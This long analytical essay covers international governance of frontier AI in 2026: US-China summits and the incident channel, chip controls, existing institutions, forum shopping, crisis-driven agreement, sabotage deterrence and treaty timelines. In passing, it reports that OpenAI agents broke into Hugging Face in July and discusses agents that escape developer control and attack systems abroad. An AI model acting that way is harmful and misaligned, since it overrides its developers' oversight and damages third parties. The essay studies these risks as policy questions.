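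Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. Afterwards Trump told NBC they had agreed that "minimum guardrails" on AI would be good but had not gone into how to define them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he opposed strong regulation of SI and would not allow it.

The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and that SI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne. The first promise would require human involvement even when a drone chooses a single target, whereas the second would let the drone choose alone if a human had approved the operation. Bessent's later summary, that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, is closer to the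 second. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that more than a week later neither side had explained how the pledge would work.

The Chinese account is vaguer still. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The article mentions neither guardrails nor a military pledge. A longer Korean-language version, Xinhua's *中 시 주석, 트럼프 대통령과 회견* (2026), reports that Trump called for more cooperation on farm goods, energy and SI, while Xi's remarks refer to AI.

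The omission doesn't amount to a denial, and a military pledge would fit Xi's general position on human control. But it is hard to hold a government to a promise that only the other government has published. In that respect, Shenzhen achieved less than Lima had two years earlier, when both sides published the narrower promise about nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, and the three reached agreements on energy and nuclear risks, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026). A three-way meeting would suit a pledge on nuclear command better than a bilateral one, since Russia has more warheads than either the US or China.

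It is not clear whether the SI Dialogue met in November. Neither Xinhua's reports on Shenzhen nor Bessent's remarks the day after the summit, as reported by AsiaOne, mention a separate session. The presidents did discuss AI on 19 November, in an hour-long meeting that also covered Taiwan, Iran and farm goods, possibly including soybeans. Either government could count that discussion as the promised exchange.

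None of these arrangements is legally binding.

| Arrangement | Who runs it | What would trigger it | What remains undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use (November 2024) | No joint body | Nothing; it applies at all times | How far AI may advise the person who decides |
| SI Dialogue, or AI Dialogue (September 2026) | Bessent and He Lifeng led the first round | Scheduled meetings | Its agenda, its experts and what it can decide |
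| Incident channel (September 2026) | Neither text names an office | An "SI incident" or "AI incident" | What counts, who calls, how soon and with what information |
| Exchange of testing practices (expected by Bessent, November 2026) | Probably the Dialogue | Nothing specified | Which tests, which models and whether China has agreed |
| Humans in military decisions (November 2026, by Bessent's account) | Nobody named | A "major" military operation, on the narrower reading | "Major", "involved" and China's own wording |
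| "Minimum guardrails" (November 2026, by Trump's account) | Nobody named | Nothing specified | What the guardrails are |

### The chip controls of 16 November

The Commerce Department set new limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips rented overseas, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent told CNBC that the H200, a second-tier chip from the American company Nvidia, was still the best China could buy with a licence. He said the rivalry over chips would not affect the agreement on military AI.

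He may be right about that agreement. He may also be right about warnings, because China would want to hear about a runaway American agent regardless of which chips it could buy. The immediate diplomacy survived too. Xi met Trump at the airport, which Ng reports he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Analysts were less sure how long the goodwill would last, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed the new chip curbs among the things that would test it.

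Limiting AI development to today's level of ability would leave China behind the United States, partly because of American chip controls, so Beijing would probably want access to chips in return. Washington could bargain with the controls by offering that access, but selling China better chips would shrink the American lead, which the administration trusts more than any agreement.

The controls may also lose value as a bargaining tool. Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s while it tried to build its own chip industry, although he thought it was many years behind. Stan found in September that the chips Washington had already licensed weren't selling. If China can do without American chips, or has decided to try, it will agree to less restraint in exchange for access to them.

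### What China wants from the talks

Chinese leaders may simply be worried. In November 2026, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at Carnegie, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a post that month on the forum LessWrong.

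The essay is good evidence that Chinese officials can now discuss such risks openly, but weaker evidence of what Beijing would sign. An essay in a party journal doesn't commit the government to anything, and two months earlier the foreign ministry was warning against fear-mongering. Beijing could consistently hold both positions, believing the danger is real while sharing other latecomers' suspicion of front-runners who call for a halt.

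China also wants the status that the talks confer. Guo has described China and the United States as the two major AI powers, and Chinese statements present the Dialogue as part of a relationship built on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". Meeting as an equal gives Beijing some of what it wants before the two sides agree on any rules. China is therefore likely to keep attending, but Washington can infer little from its attendance about how much it would concede.

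China has not accepted that it and the US should settle AI governance between themselves. When a reporter asked in September whether the Dialogue would be enough for global AI governance, Guo replied that the UN should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China is also founding its own AI organisation, and Roytburg noted that it was using open-source AI to court other countries while it talked to Washington. Before the New York talks, Bessent told Curi and Caputo that he expected to discuss both open-weight and closed models. That discussion is likely to be harder than the one about a phone line, because any limit on publishing weights would restrict one of China's main ways of winning support abroad.

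### Do talks without limits only buy time?

The presidents met three times between May and November 2026, but no developer in either country has to do anything differently as a result. Critics can reasonably say that the talks let both governments look responsible while they continue to race. On this view, the Dialogue might do harm if it relieves pressure for something stronger.

Supporters reply that arms control often began with hotlines. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Washington needed about twelve hours to receive and decode one of Nikita Khrushchev's messages. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a memorandum on a direct line in June 1963, and less than seven weeks later they and Britain signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. The first limits on the two countries' long-range missiles followed in 1972. Berkowitz reported that some people have likened the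 incident channel to the "red telephone" of those years, although the original hotline was a teletype machine.

The hotline came before the treaties but didn't necessarily lead to them. Test ban negotiations had begun in 1958, and the Cuban missile crisis pushed both the hotline and the test ban forward. The July break-in frightened people far less than that crisis did. The 1963 hotline memorandum was also more precise than anything published about the AI channel, with an annex that specified the circuits and equipment.

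A line is also useful only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers. Beijing refused, even though the two militaries already had a line. The AI channel could fail in the same way if either government refuses to answer to show anger.

A less famous agreement from 1971 is probably the better model. In it, Washington and Moscow promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk war. They already had the hotline, and the agreement specified when they had to use it. A similar text for AI could cover agents that escape a developer's control and attack systems abroad, set a deadline for the first call, and require each government to make its own developers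 report such events. It would not limit research or require inspectors. Agreeing on a definition of "incident" would be a modest goal for the G20 summit in Miami in December, where Trump and Xi expect to meet again.

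## The case for building on existing institutions

If Trump and Xi want to agree in Miami on a definition of an AI incident, their officials can start from existing work. The OECD already has a taxonomy of incidents, and California and New York have coordinated their definitions, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Many researchers would handle most of AI governance this way, by giving new tasks to existing bodies and leaving treaties for later.

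Existing bodies already have staff, members and working procedures, which a new agency could spend years acquiring. By early 2025 SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, had members from 59 countries and had published 21 standards, according to *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025). These bodies can also revise their rules without any parliament's approval. In 2024 the OECD finished a framework for companies to report how they follow the G7's code of conduct for advanced AI, and an updated version followed in May 2026. A treaty can also leave such updates to a technical body, but states have to ratify the treaty first.

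Specialised bodies also know their own fields. Chesterman (2026) points out in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that maritime law long defined a ship as a "manned" vessel. The International Maritime Organization is better placed to work out how the law should treat crewless ships than a general AI agency would be. The IAEA has begun work on AI in nuclear power, and the World Health Organization on AI in medicine. Frontier models are harder to assign to one body, because the same model can be used in a power plant, a hospital and a shipping office, and can help someone attack all three. Anyone who wants to spread the work across many bodies has to explain who would deal with the model itself.

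### From standards to a regime complex

In *Standards for AI Governance*, Cihon (2019) made an early case for relying on standards bodies. By 2017, ISO 14001, a standard for managing a company's environmental impact, had more than 360,000 certificates in 171 countries, even though getting one could cost over $100,000 per site. Companies will evidently pay a good deal to meet a voluntary standard, but that doesn't show that the environment benefited much. Cihon also warned that standards would not be a complete solution for AI. He expected the most difficulty with safety in basic research, which is far removed from the products customers buy.

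Others wanted a single new agency to help create uniform standards, as *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) proposed. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) weighed the two approaches without choosing one. A central body would have more political influence. The World Trade Organization (WTO), for example, is so powerful that environmental negotiators have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. Small countries and campaign groups would also spend less taking part in one body than in a dozen. But a central body would take a long time to set up and might adapt badly afterwards. Cihon, Maas and Kemp recommended watching whether existing bodies contradicted one another, worked together and filled gaps.

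Existing institutions have cooperated fairly well since then. The G7 wrote a code of conduct, and the OECD built the reporting system for it. In 2024 the OECD also joined forces with the Global Partnership on AI, which had many of the same members. Institutions have done less well at filling gaps. Cihon and his co-authors listed highly advanced AI among the problems that international law did not clearly cover, and six years later no international body could investigate the break-in at Hugging Face.

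In 2023, OpenAI's founders called for an "IAEA for superintelligence". Less than a year later, Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) concluded that the search for a single institution had faded. Carnegie preferred a regime complex because its members can divide the work, governments can choose who takes part on each subject, and much of the work can go ahead without treaties. However, the G7 can move quickly partly because China isn't in it, but a G7 agreement on frontier AI leaves out one side of the race.

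*International AI Institutions*, the review by Maas and Villalobos, sorts possible bodies into seven models by what they do:

- building scientific consensus
- building political consensus and setting norms
- coordinating policy and regulation
- enforcing standards or restrictions
- stabilising crises and responding to emergencies
- running joint research
- sharing benefits or access

By late 2026 the UN had a scientific panel, the OECD and the G7 were setting norms, and several bodies were working on access for poorer countries. No international body was enforcing restrictions on frontier models, the task treaty supporters care about most.

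In his 2025 book *Architectures of Global AI Governance*, Matthijs Maas argues that many overlapping bodies can experiment and learn from one another. He would rather regulate dangerous capabilities than ban techniques, since most techniques also have harmless uses. In a review of the book, Chesterman objects that Maas says too little about power. Companies decide what to build, how quickly and when to release it, and they may have little reason to follow anyone's institutional design. Chesterman adds that major new institutions are usually created only after a crisis, as the UN was after the Second World War. That is at least as big a problem for supporters of a new agency, because if only a disaster can produce one, governments will have to work with existing bodies until then.

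Some writers no longer see fragmentation as a failure. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* predicts that governance will emerge where organisations use AI, such as banks and hospitals. Oweke worries in *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In* that further fragmentation would make cross-border harm harder to manage. Both can be right, because a hospital can follow local rules without causing other countries much trouble, but those rules aren't enough to deal with an escaped AI agent.

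### How a body without powers can change behaviour

An institution can change behaviour just by giving everyone the same terms and measurements. Suppose two safety institutes each choose format A or B for reporting test results, and each benefits only if the formats match. Once both use A, neither gains by switching alone, so nobody has to police the agreement. Cihon calls such specifications network standards and compares them to telephones, which are more useful the more people they can reach.

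Shared definitions let governments say precisely what they are promising, though they don't remove the temptation to race. Even rivals seem able to agree on them. Maas and Villalobos cite research that found American and Chinese experts readily collaborate on technical AI standards, while governments are much less willing to work together on ethical ones.

*New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) summarises an off-the-record meeting held in April 2026. Participants said the OECD's principles and its definition of AI come closest to a universal reference point. They also wanted guides showing how far a company that follows one framework, such as ISO/IEC 42001, already satisfies the others.

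A standard has more force when market access depends on it, because large companies and governments can require it in their contracts. Companies that must meet a strict rule in one large market also have a reason to want it everywhere. Cihon recounts that after the United States restricted chemicals that damage the ozone layer, the chemical company DuPont lobbied for a global agreement so that its foreign competitors would face similar rules. A developer that must test its models in Europe might likewise want its rivals to test theirs. But DuPont could sell substitutes, while a developer that can't release its best model has only a weaker one to offer, so it has more reason to fight the rule at home.

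Peer pressure depends on companies answering the same questions in public, so that customers and ministers can see who gave a vague answer or none. The pressure weakens if leaders lose interest. In June 2026, a month after the OECD updated its reporting framework, the G7 leaders had lunch with AI executives in Évian, but their final texts didn't mention the framework. Aviation regulators use market access as well as publicity. The International Civil Aviation Organization publishes its safety audits of governments, and its members are supposed to keep airlines that break the rules out of their airspace. But the organisation rests on a treaty, and AI has no equivalent.

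### One duty, four bodies

Suppose governments want someone to test every frontier model before release, to find out whether it could help a user make a biological weapon or break into a network.

A standards body would write the testing procedure, specifying how many attempts the testers get, which tools the model can use, whether its safeguards are on and what counts as a failure. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, held a workshop on AI testing in July 2026. But *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) noted that international work on AI standards had long focused on market efficiency and ethics. A published standard also couldn't contain the most sensitive questions about weapons.

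A safety institute would write those questions and run the tests, using specialists and, where necessary, classified information. By May 2026 the American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. CAISI could warn a developer about a dangerous model but had no power to block it.

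At a summit, heads of government and chief executives would publicly promise that all major developers will submit to testing by a certain date. A summit can't settle the technical details, and a later government can ignore what its predecessor signed.

A national regulator would make the test compulsory and punish developers that skipped it. EU law already does both for the largest models. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before its release, but it rules out any licensing requirement and doesn't directly mention testing. It puts the Treasury and two security agencies in charge, while CAISI's parent agency is only consulted. Tanner and colleagues say it is unclear whether CAISI will use this access in its evaluations. The agencies that receive access to a model may therefore be working separately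 from CAISI, which has the tests.

Kerry and colleagues favour dispersed governance partly because it has no single point of failure. They compare it to the internet, where traffic can take another path if one connection breaks. Dispersal provides this kind of backup when the bodies do the same job. If four institutes each had an 80% chance of spotting a dangerous model, and their mistakes were unrelated, at least one would spot it 99.8% of the time. But the four bodies in this example do different jobs, so dividing the work among them is useful but doesn't provide backups. If the duty needs all of them, and each has an 80% chance of doing its part, they fulfil it only 41% of the time. A determined regulator could manage without the summit, which raises the figure to 51%.

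Even if all four did their part, a duty to test before release would not prevent accidents during testing, such as the July break-in. Rules for running tests safely would have to apply inside the laboratory, where Cihon expected standards to work less well.

### Forum shopping

When several bodies cover the same subject, governments can choose whichever one suits them. Political scientists call this forum shopping, and it is the main objection to relying on many weak bodies. When a UN trade body tried to take up intellectual property, rich countries moved the subject to another UN agency and then to the WTO, despite protests from developing countries. Companies can do the same. Cihon and colleagues noted that leading AI firms joined the OECD's expert group but didn't seem to give UN forums the same priority.

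How much forum shopping weakens the rules depends on what each forum controls. If five jurisdictions have different testing rules and a developer only has to satisfy one of them, it can choose the weakest. But if each jurisdiction requires developers to meet its own rules before selling there, a developer that wants all five markets has to meet the strictest. Mutual recognition, in which regulators accept one another's tests, spares companies from repeating work but can let them choose the weakest rule again. Participants in the April meeting wanted more recognition across borders, though some warned that harmonisation could drift towards the lowest common denominator. A minimum standard for testers would reduce that risk, and Singapore has started accrediting independent testers.

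Weaker states have less opportunity to choose among forums. The United States led most of the successful cases, and Schoemaker (2026) argues in *The Politics of Inevitability* that competing American, Chinese and UN models narrow the choices of countries with limited capacity. But moving to another forum can also produce stricter rules. Campaigners against landmines left a stalled UN forum and won a ban elsewhere, and opponents of autonomous weapons have threatened to do the same.

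Separate bodies can also unintentionally work against each other. From 1987, the Montreal Protocol encouraged hydrofluorocarbons as substitutes for chemicals that did more damage to the ozone layer, even though hydrofluorocarbons are potent greenhouse gases. Governments took almost thirty years to agree on a correction. In AI, one body could promote open-weight models to help poorer countries while another tried to stop dangerous models from spreading.

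A single body might avoid that contradiction, but it could easily stall. Nineteen countries took eight months to negotiate a 26% tariff cut in 1947. The trade round that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to cut tariffs by 38%. A single body also has to choose between strict rules and wide membership. Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but the United States later left.

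Capture is a risk under either arrangement. A central agency lets lobbyists concentrate on one place, and critics accused the World Health Organization of yielding to corporate influence during the 2009 flu pandemic. With many bodies, the richest companies and governments can afford to send people to every meeting, while small organisations already struggle to take part in ISO. Brookings (2024) also warned that governments' growing involvement in standards could undermine the expert-led process that makes them useful. Cihon and colleagues called a badly designed central body potentially "a fate worse than fragmentation", and a central agency does carry an added danger, because governments could use a captured or ineffective one as a reason to block anything better.

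Governments can start with separate arrangements and merge them later. The WTO grew out of an earlier trade agreement and many smaller ones, but that took almost half a century, and frontier AI developers release new models every few months.

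## The case that neither route will work until incentives change

Supporters of a treaty and supporters of existing institutions mostly disagree about what form governance should take. Both tend to assume that governments would accept limits on frontier AI under the right arrangement. Sceptics think governments don't want limits yet, and that no arrangement will succeed until governments' interests change. Some sceptics would prepare for that change, while others would rather have governments threaten their rivals or make society harder to damage.

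### Agreement after interests shift

In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht argues that governments won't agree on meaningful rules before powerful AI arrives, though they may agree on narrow ones in reaction to it. In his account, the United States needs little from other countries on AI because it could change the rules for its own developers through state or federal law. Both the United States and China would have to give outsiders some access to closely guarded models before anyone could check compliance. Other countries might want rules more, but Leicht thinks their governments know and care less about AI than the two governments they hope to constrain.

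The claim about the United States is the weakest of these. American law can't make a Chinese developer secure its models or report an escaped agent, and Bessent's remarks about shared risks suggest that the US government knows this.

Leicht also thinks that governments will keep changing their minds about what AI is. The EU's AI Act began as a technical law about consumer markets. Once AI became politically important, ministers reopened compromises that officials had already reached, and the Act almost failed. An international negotiation could go through several such upheavals. But the Act did pass and now applies to American companies, so a negotiation can survive such an upheaval.

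His main historical example is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The naval race continued after the First World War despite its cost and good arguments for stopping. According to Leicht, it stopped only when Britain could no longer afford it and the United States had little need for more ships. The treaty fixed the battleship fleets of the United States, Britain and Japan in a ratio of 5 to 5 to 3, with smaller shares for France and Italy. Competition then moved to cruisers, whose numbers the treaty didn't limit, and in 1934 Japan, whose interests the treaty no longer served, gave notice that it would leave.

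For AI, the equivalent would be a race that starts to hurt the countries leading it. There are small signs of this. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, wrote in late September that OpenAI had paused training for a second time since July. But a company pausing to fix a problem is far from a government finding the race too harmful to continue, and the Trump administration still thought the American lead was worth the drawbacks.

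Leicht would use the time before such a shift to brief countries that often host or broker negotiations, such as Switzerland and Qatar, so that they understand AI when a crisis comes. He would also write short, modular proposals that leaders could adopt in part at a late-night meeting. A binding limit on frontier AI would be strong evidence against his view if the United States and China signed it while both still saw benefits and few drawbacks in racing.

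### Waiting for a crisis

A falling budget ended the naval race, but other sceptics expect governments to act on AI only after a disaster. Chesterman traces the IAEA to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the taboo on chemical weapons to their use in the First World War. He also cites an exception, the Montreal Protocol, which governments agreed to before damage to the ozone layer had caused a catastrophe.

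Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, explain how a crisis could lead to new rules. A visible shock makes inaction harder to sustain, shortens the time for decisions and weakens the people who normally block them. Lasting rules then depend on whether leaders present the event as a shared threat, someone has recognised authority to act, institutions already exist to carry out decisions, and the main players' interests stay aligned once attention fades.

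The financial crisis of 2007–08 met these conditions unusually well. Banks failed in all the major economies at once, experts understood how the trouble spread, and central banks and the G20 already existed. Governments created the Financial Stability Board and agreed stricter capital rules for banks. In 2017, the malicious software WannaCry locked more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Governments did much less in response, strengthening their national cyber agencies and clarifying some norms.

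After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, governments took five months to adopt a convention on notifying one another of nuclear accidents and eight years to adopt one on the safety of nuclear power stations. After a crisis, governments may therefore accept a duty to warn long before they accept limits on the dangerous activity.

Wilkinson and her co-authors want governments to prepare now by giving safety institutes emergency powers, building ways to shut down or patch models quickly, and agreeing in advance which risks are unacceptable. If a severe AI disaster hit all the major powers when they were prepared and still led to no binding rules, that would count against the crisis thesis. COVID-19 comes fairly close to such a case. It harmed every country, but members of the World Health Organization didn't adopt a pandemic agreement until May 2025. Wilkinson and her co-authors reasonably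 treat it as a warning about improvised responses, but supporters of the thesis can always explain a disappointing result by saying that the crisis was too small or that governments were badly prepared.

Supporters of a treaty object that if the first real disaster is a superintelligence nobody can control, there may be no governments left to learn from it.

### What the summer of 2026 changed

The Chatham House paper appeared in March 2026, four months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the following months are a fair test of it. Fear did move AI up the agenda. Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) put it at the top of the list for the September summit because of concern about catastrophic risks. That month, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade above 10% (Bryant,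 *A.I. policy paralysis at a time of A.I. panic*, 2026), and Altman told the UN Security Council that even 0.1% would be unacceptable.

| Step | Before the July break-in | By early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US-China talks on AI | Agreed in May | First round in September |
| US-China incident channel | None | Agreed, with no published definition of an incident |
| Security Council meetings on AI | Since 2023 | Another in September |
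| "Guardrails" between Trump and Xi | Discussed in May | Accepted in principle by Trump, undefined |
| Binding limits on frontier training | None | None |
| International body with power to investigate an incident | None | None |

The incident channel is the clearest new step, though there is little sign that either government had previously refused one. Trump's shift from opposing guardrails in September to accepting "minimum" ones in November is a better example of a change in position. The Security Council session where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face spoke had a precedent, since an Anthropic co-founder had addressed the Council's first meeting on AI three years earlier. The EU's new enforcement powers took effect in August on a timetable set in 2024.

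Governments still refused outside limits. *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI* (Hendrix, 2026) reported that Trump rejected any "globalist scheme of control" for AI in his General Assembly speech. Nigeria's vice-president said his country would not surrender its technological future to "paranoia". Emmanuel Macron proposed that independent countries pool their computing power to build their own frontier model, which would add another competitor. Britain announced a defence partnership on AI with the United States.

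The American government's most forceful action of the year came before the break-in. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that the government kept two of the country's most capable models offline worldwide for 18 days in June. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) warned that, until Congress acts, developers can lose their flagship products with little notice. Washington was evidently willing to stop a model on its own authority, but both before and after July it was unwilling to give other governments a say. This fits Leicht's account of American interests better than the idea that a shock ends resistance.

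The events of July don't refute the crisis thesis, mainly because they were a weak test of it. The attack hurt two companies, and the main powers didn't suffer together as they did in 2008. Judging by Chernobyl, a warning line with no limits is also roughly what one would expect in the first few months. But the evidence fits equally well with governments never accepting limits. Supporters could make the thesis easier to test by stating now how large a crisis would have to be and how soon binding rules should follow.

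### What preparation can change

Even if only a crisis can produce agreement, governments will probably choose from whatever plans are ready. For example, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the Washington naval conference in November 1921 with a detailed plan that named ships to scrap, and the delegates signed the treaty less than three months later. The shift in interests made a deal possible, but Hughes' plan strongly influenced its terms. Leicht himself cites the Treaty of Versailles as a warning of what can happen when angry leaders push experts aside.

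Treaty supporters and Leicht therefore agree that drafts should be written and disagree mainly about how much each should cover. MIRI's draft combines limits on chips, training and research that depend on one another. Leicht would rather have provisions that work on their own. For example, a rule on reporting escaped agents could be adopted without the rest, while a cap on training would achieve little if nobody could count the chips.

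Chatham House suggests drafting agreements before a crisis and settling enforcement, burden-sharing and sovereignty only when governments are ready to approve the texts. That would make drafting easier, but it would postpone the terms that determine whether governments would gain by cheating. Leaders under pressure might sign a text without penalties or inspectors, then lose interest before anyone added them.

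Tools for checking compliance are therefore probably more valuable to prepare than the text of an agreement, because diplomats can write a clause overnight but engineers need longer to design, test and install trusted monitoring equipment. Leicht accepts that researchers have made progress on such tools but doubts that suspicious governments would trust them. The September summit also shows that a prepared draft isn't enough unless someone brings it to the negotiations. The two governments left "incident" undefined despite the taxonomy from the OECD, of which China is not a member.

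### Deterrence without an agreement

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect fear of sabotage to restrain rival countries. If one country tried to dominate through AI, others would sabotage its efforts, with anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Since every country would expect this, none would try. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

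The threat of sabotage can deter a country from racing only if sabotage would leave it worse off than holding back. In the race game from the treaty debate, a country gets 4 if it races alone and 3 if both sides hold back. Suppose sabotage succeeds with probability s and leaves the racer with 1. Racing is then worth 4(1 − s) + s, or 4 − 3s, so holding back is better once s is above one third, which isn't a demanding condition. But if sabotage only delays the project and leaves the racer with 3.5, racing is worth at least 3.5 however likely sabotage is, so the threat can't deter it.

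*Against racing to AGI*, a 2025 paper, finds deterrence promising overall but considers it implausible that deterrence would halt AI permanently. It could slow the most advanced projects for a while, but sabotage could also lead to military escalation. If developers protected their systems well enough against hackers, deterrence would rely on the threat of missiles alone, which would be far more dangerous.

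Deterrence also needs more cooperation than it first appears to. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that governments spell out how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and allow some transparency into them. They consider preparing cyberattacks a manageable technical task, but class defining the thresholds for an attack and monitoring rival projects as "wicked" problems, which are much messier. The July break-in makes those problems look worse, because a government expecting sabotage could easily mistake a runaway agent for the start of an attack. A country that relied on deterrence would therefore need the incident channel more than any other country would.

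Hendrycks and his co-authors thought in 2025 that MAIM already described the position of the AI superpowers. Both have kept racing since, so either no project has yet looked threatening enough to attack, or the threat of attack isn't deterring anyone. The clearest evidence against their view would be a government that detected a rival's bid for dominance and let it continue, or sabotage that provoked retaliation without stopping the project.

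### Resilience at home

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If so, a country can't rely on keeping dangerous AI out of the wrong hands and has to limit the damage instead. They think it has some time to do this, because people and organisations change more slowly than AI improves. They want a broad set of defences centred on resilience, and serious reform of institutions. They say slowing AI down can buy valuable time, but they object to treating it as the main way to keep society safe.

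Countries can build resilience without waiting for their rivals in the AI race, which is its great advantage. A hospital that secures its computers is safer whatever China or the United States does, and it needs no foreign inspectors. The difficulty is getting organisations to act. Microsoft released a fix for the flaw behind WannaCry two months before the attack, but many organisations, including parts of Britain's health service, had not installed it.

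The argument holds only if institutions have time to adapt. AI that could automate AI research might improve faster than they could respond, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to test regularly for this ability. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers that frontier agents produced. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended work, so success in mathematics alone would not refute their view. Agents that reliably did original, open-ended AI research would be much stronger evidence against it, especially if progress then sped up sharply. Resilience would also offer little protection against a superintelligence that could defeat every defence at once.

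### The questions that divide the four positions

The sceptics part from supporters of a treaty, a US-China agreement and existing institutions on six questions:

- Treaty supporters believe governments could agree on limits in time and keep to them, while sceptics expect AI to change faster than diplomats can negotiate.
- Any limit on training requires a way to detect cheating that both Washington and Beijing would trust, and it is unclear whether one can be ready soon enough.
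- Supporters of existing institutions expect laws and contracts to give technical standards force, but that may not reach dangerous work inside a laboratory.
- If voluntary pledges change how developers behave, governments lose less by waiting for binding rules.
- An agreement between two countries could cover most frontier training today, but others may catch up or reject rules they had no part in writing.
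- Nobody has shown how much the rest of the world can achieve while the United States refuses outside limits on its developers.

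## How long treaties take and whether they work

Governments took about two years to get from talks to a treaty in force on ozone-destroying chemicals, and about seventeen on chemical weapons. These cases can support opposite views on whether a treaty on frontier AI could arrive in time. A treaty that limited AI training would have more in common with the one on chemical weapons.

### From first talks to legal force

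| Treaty | Talks began | Opened for signature | Entered into force | Talks to signature | Signature to force | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | August 1965 | July 1968 | March 1970 | 2 years 11 months | 1 year 8 months | 4 years 7 months |
| Biological Weapons Convention | July 1969 | April 1972 | March 1975 | 2 years 9 months | 2 years 11 months | 5 years 8 months |
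| Chemical Weapons Convention | March 1980 | January 1993 | April 1997 | 12 years 10 months | 4 years 3 months | 17 years 1 month |
| Montreal Protocol (ozone) | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 9 months | 1 year 4 months | 2 years 1 month |
| Council of Europe AI convention | April 2022 | September 2024 | Not in force | 2 years 5 months | 2 years 3 months so far | 4 years 8 months so far |

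The totals depend on where the count starts. The NPT row starts with the first American draft, but counting from December 1961, when the UN General Assembly called for such an agreement, would make the total more than eight years. The Montreal Protocol took seven years counting from January 1982, when governments began work on the ozone layer. That work first produced the Vienna Convention of 1985, a framework that set no limits. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, traces the AI convention back to May 2019, almost three years before the formal negotiations. The table also leaves out treaties that governments never finished, so it makes the process look quicker than it usually is.

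Montreal's negotiators had advantages besides the framework. A few companies made most of the chemicals, some of them had substitutes to sell, and British scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. The NPT negotiations went fairly quickly because the United States and the Soviet Union wrote the treaty mainly to keep other countries from getting weapons that both already had. They could also leave the inspections to the IAEA, which had existed since 1957.

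Negotiators finished the Biological Weapons Convention quickly, partly because they left out inspections. Richard Nixon had already given up American biological weapons in November 1969, so the United States gave up little by joining. The Chemical Weapons Convention was slow, largely because governments insisted on inspections. The Soviet Union did not accept mandatory short-notice inspections until 1987, and rules for inspectors take up most of the final text. Governments also argued for years about inspectors for the 1963 nuclear test ban. The last round of talks took less than two weeks because the three governments negotiating it banned only the tests they could detect from a distance and still allowed underground tests.

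Like the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty that capped training runs would limit the countries that wrote it and would probably need inspectors, in this case in their data centres. Cold War hostility accounts for some of the seventeen years that convention took, and frightened governments might move faster. A treaty requiring countries to report escaped AI agents would be much easier to agree on and could plausibly take months, as the nuclear notification convention did after Chernobyl.

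Slow talks would be especially bad for a compute threshold, because algorithms keep improving. At Scher and colleagues' rate of threefold a year, the compute needed for a given level of ability would fall by a factor of about 150 (3^4.58) over the four years and seven months that the NPT took. To rule out the same abilities, negotiators who began with a limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to lower it to about 6.5 × 10^21 by the time it took effect, which is below the level at which MIRI's draft would require approval.

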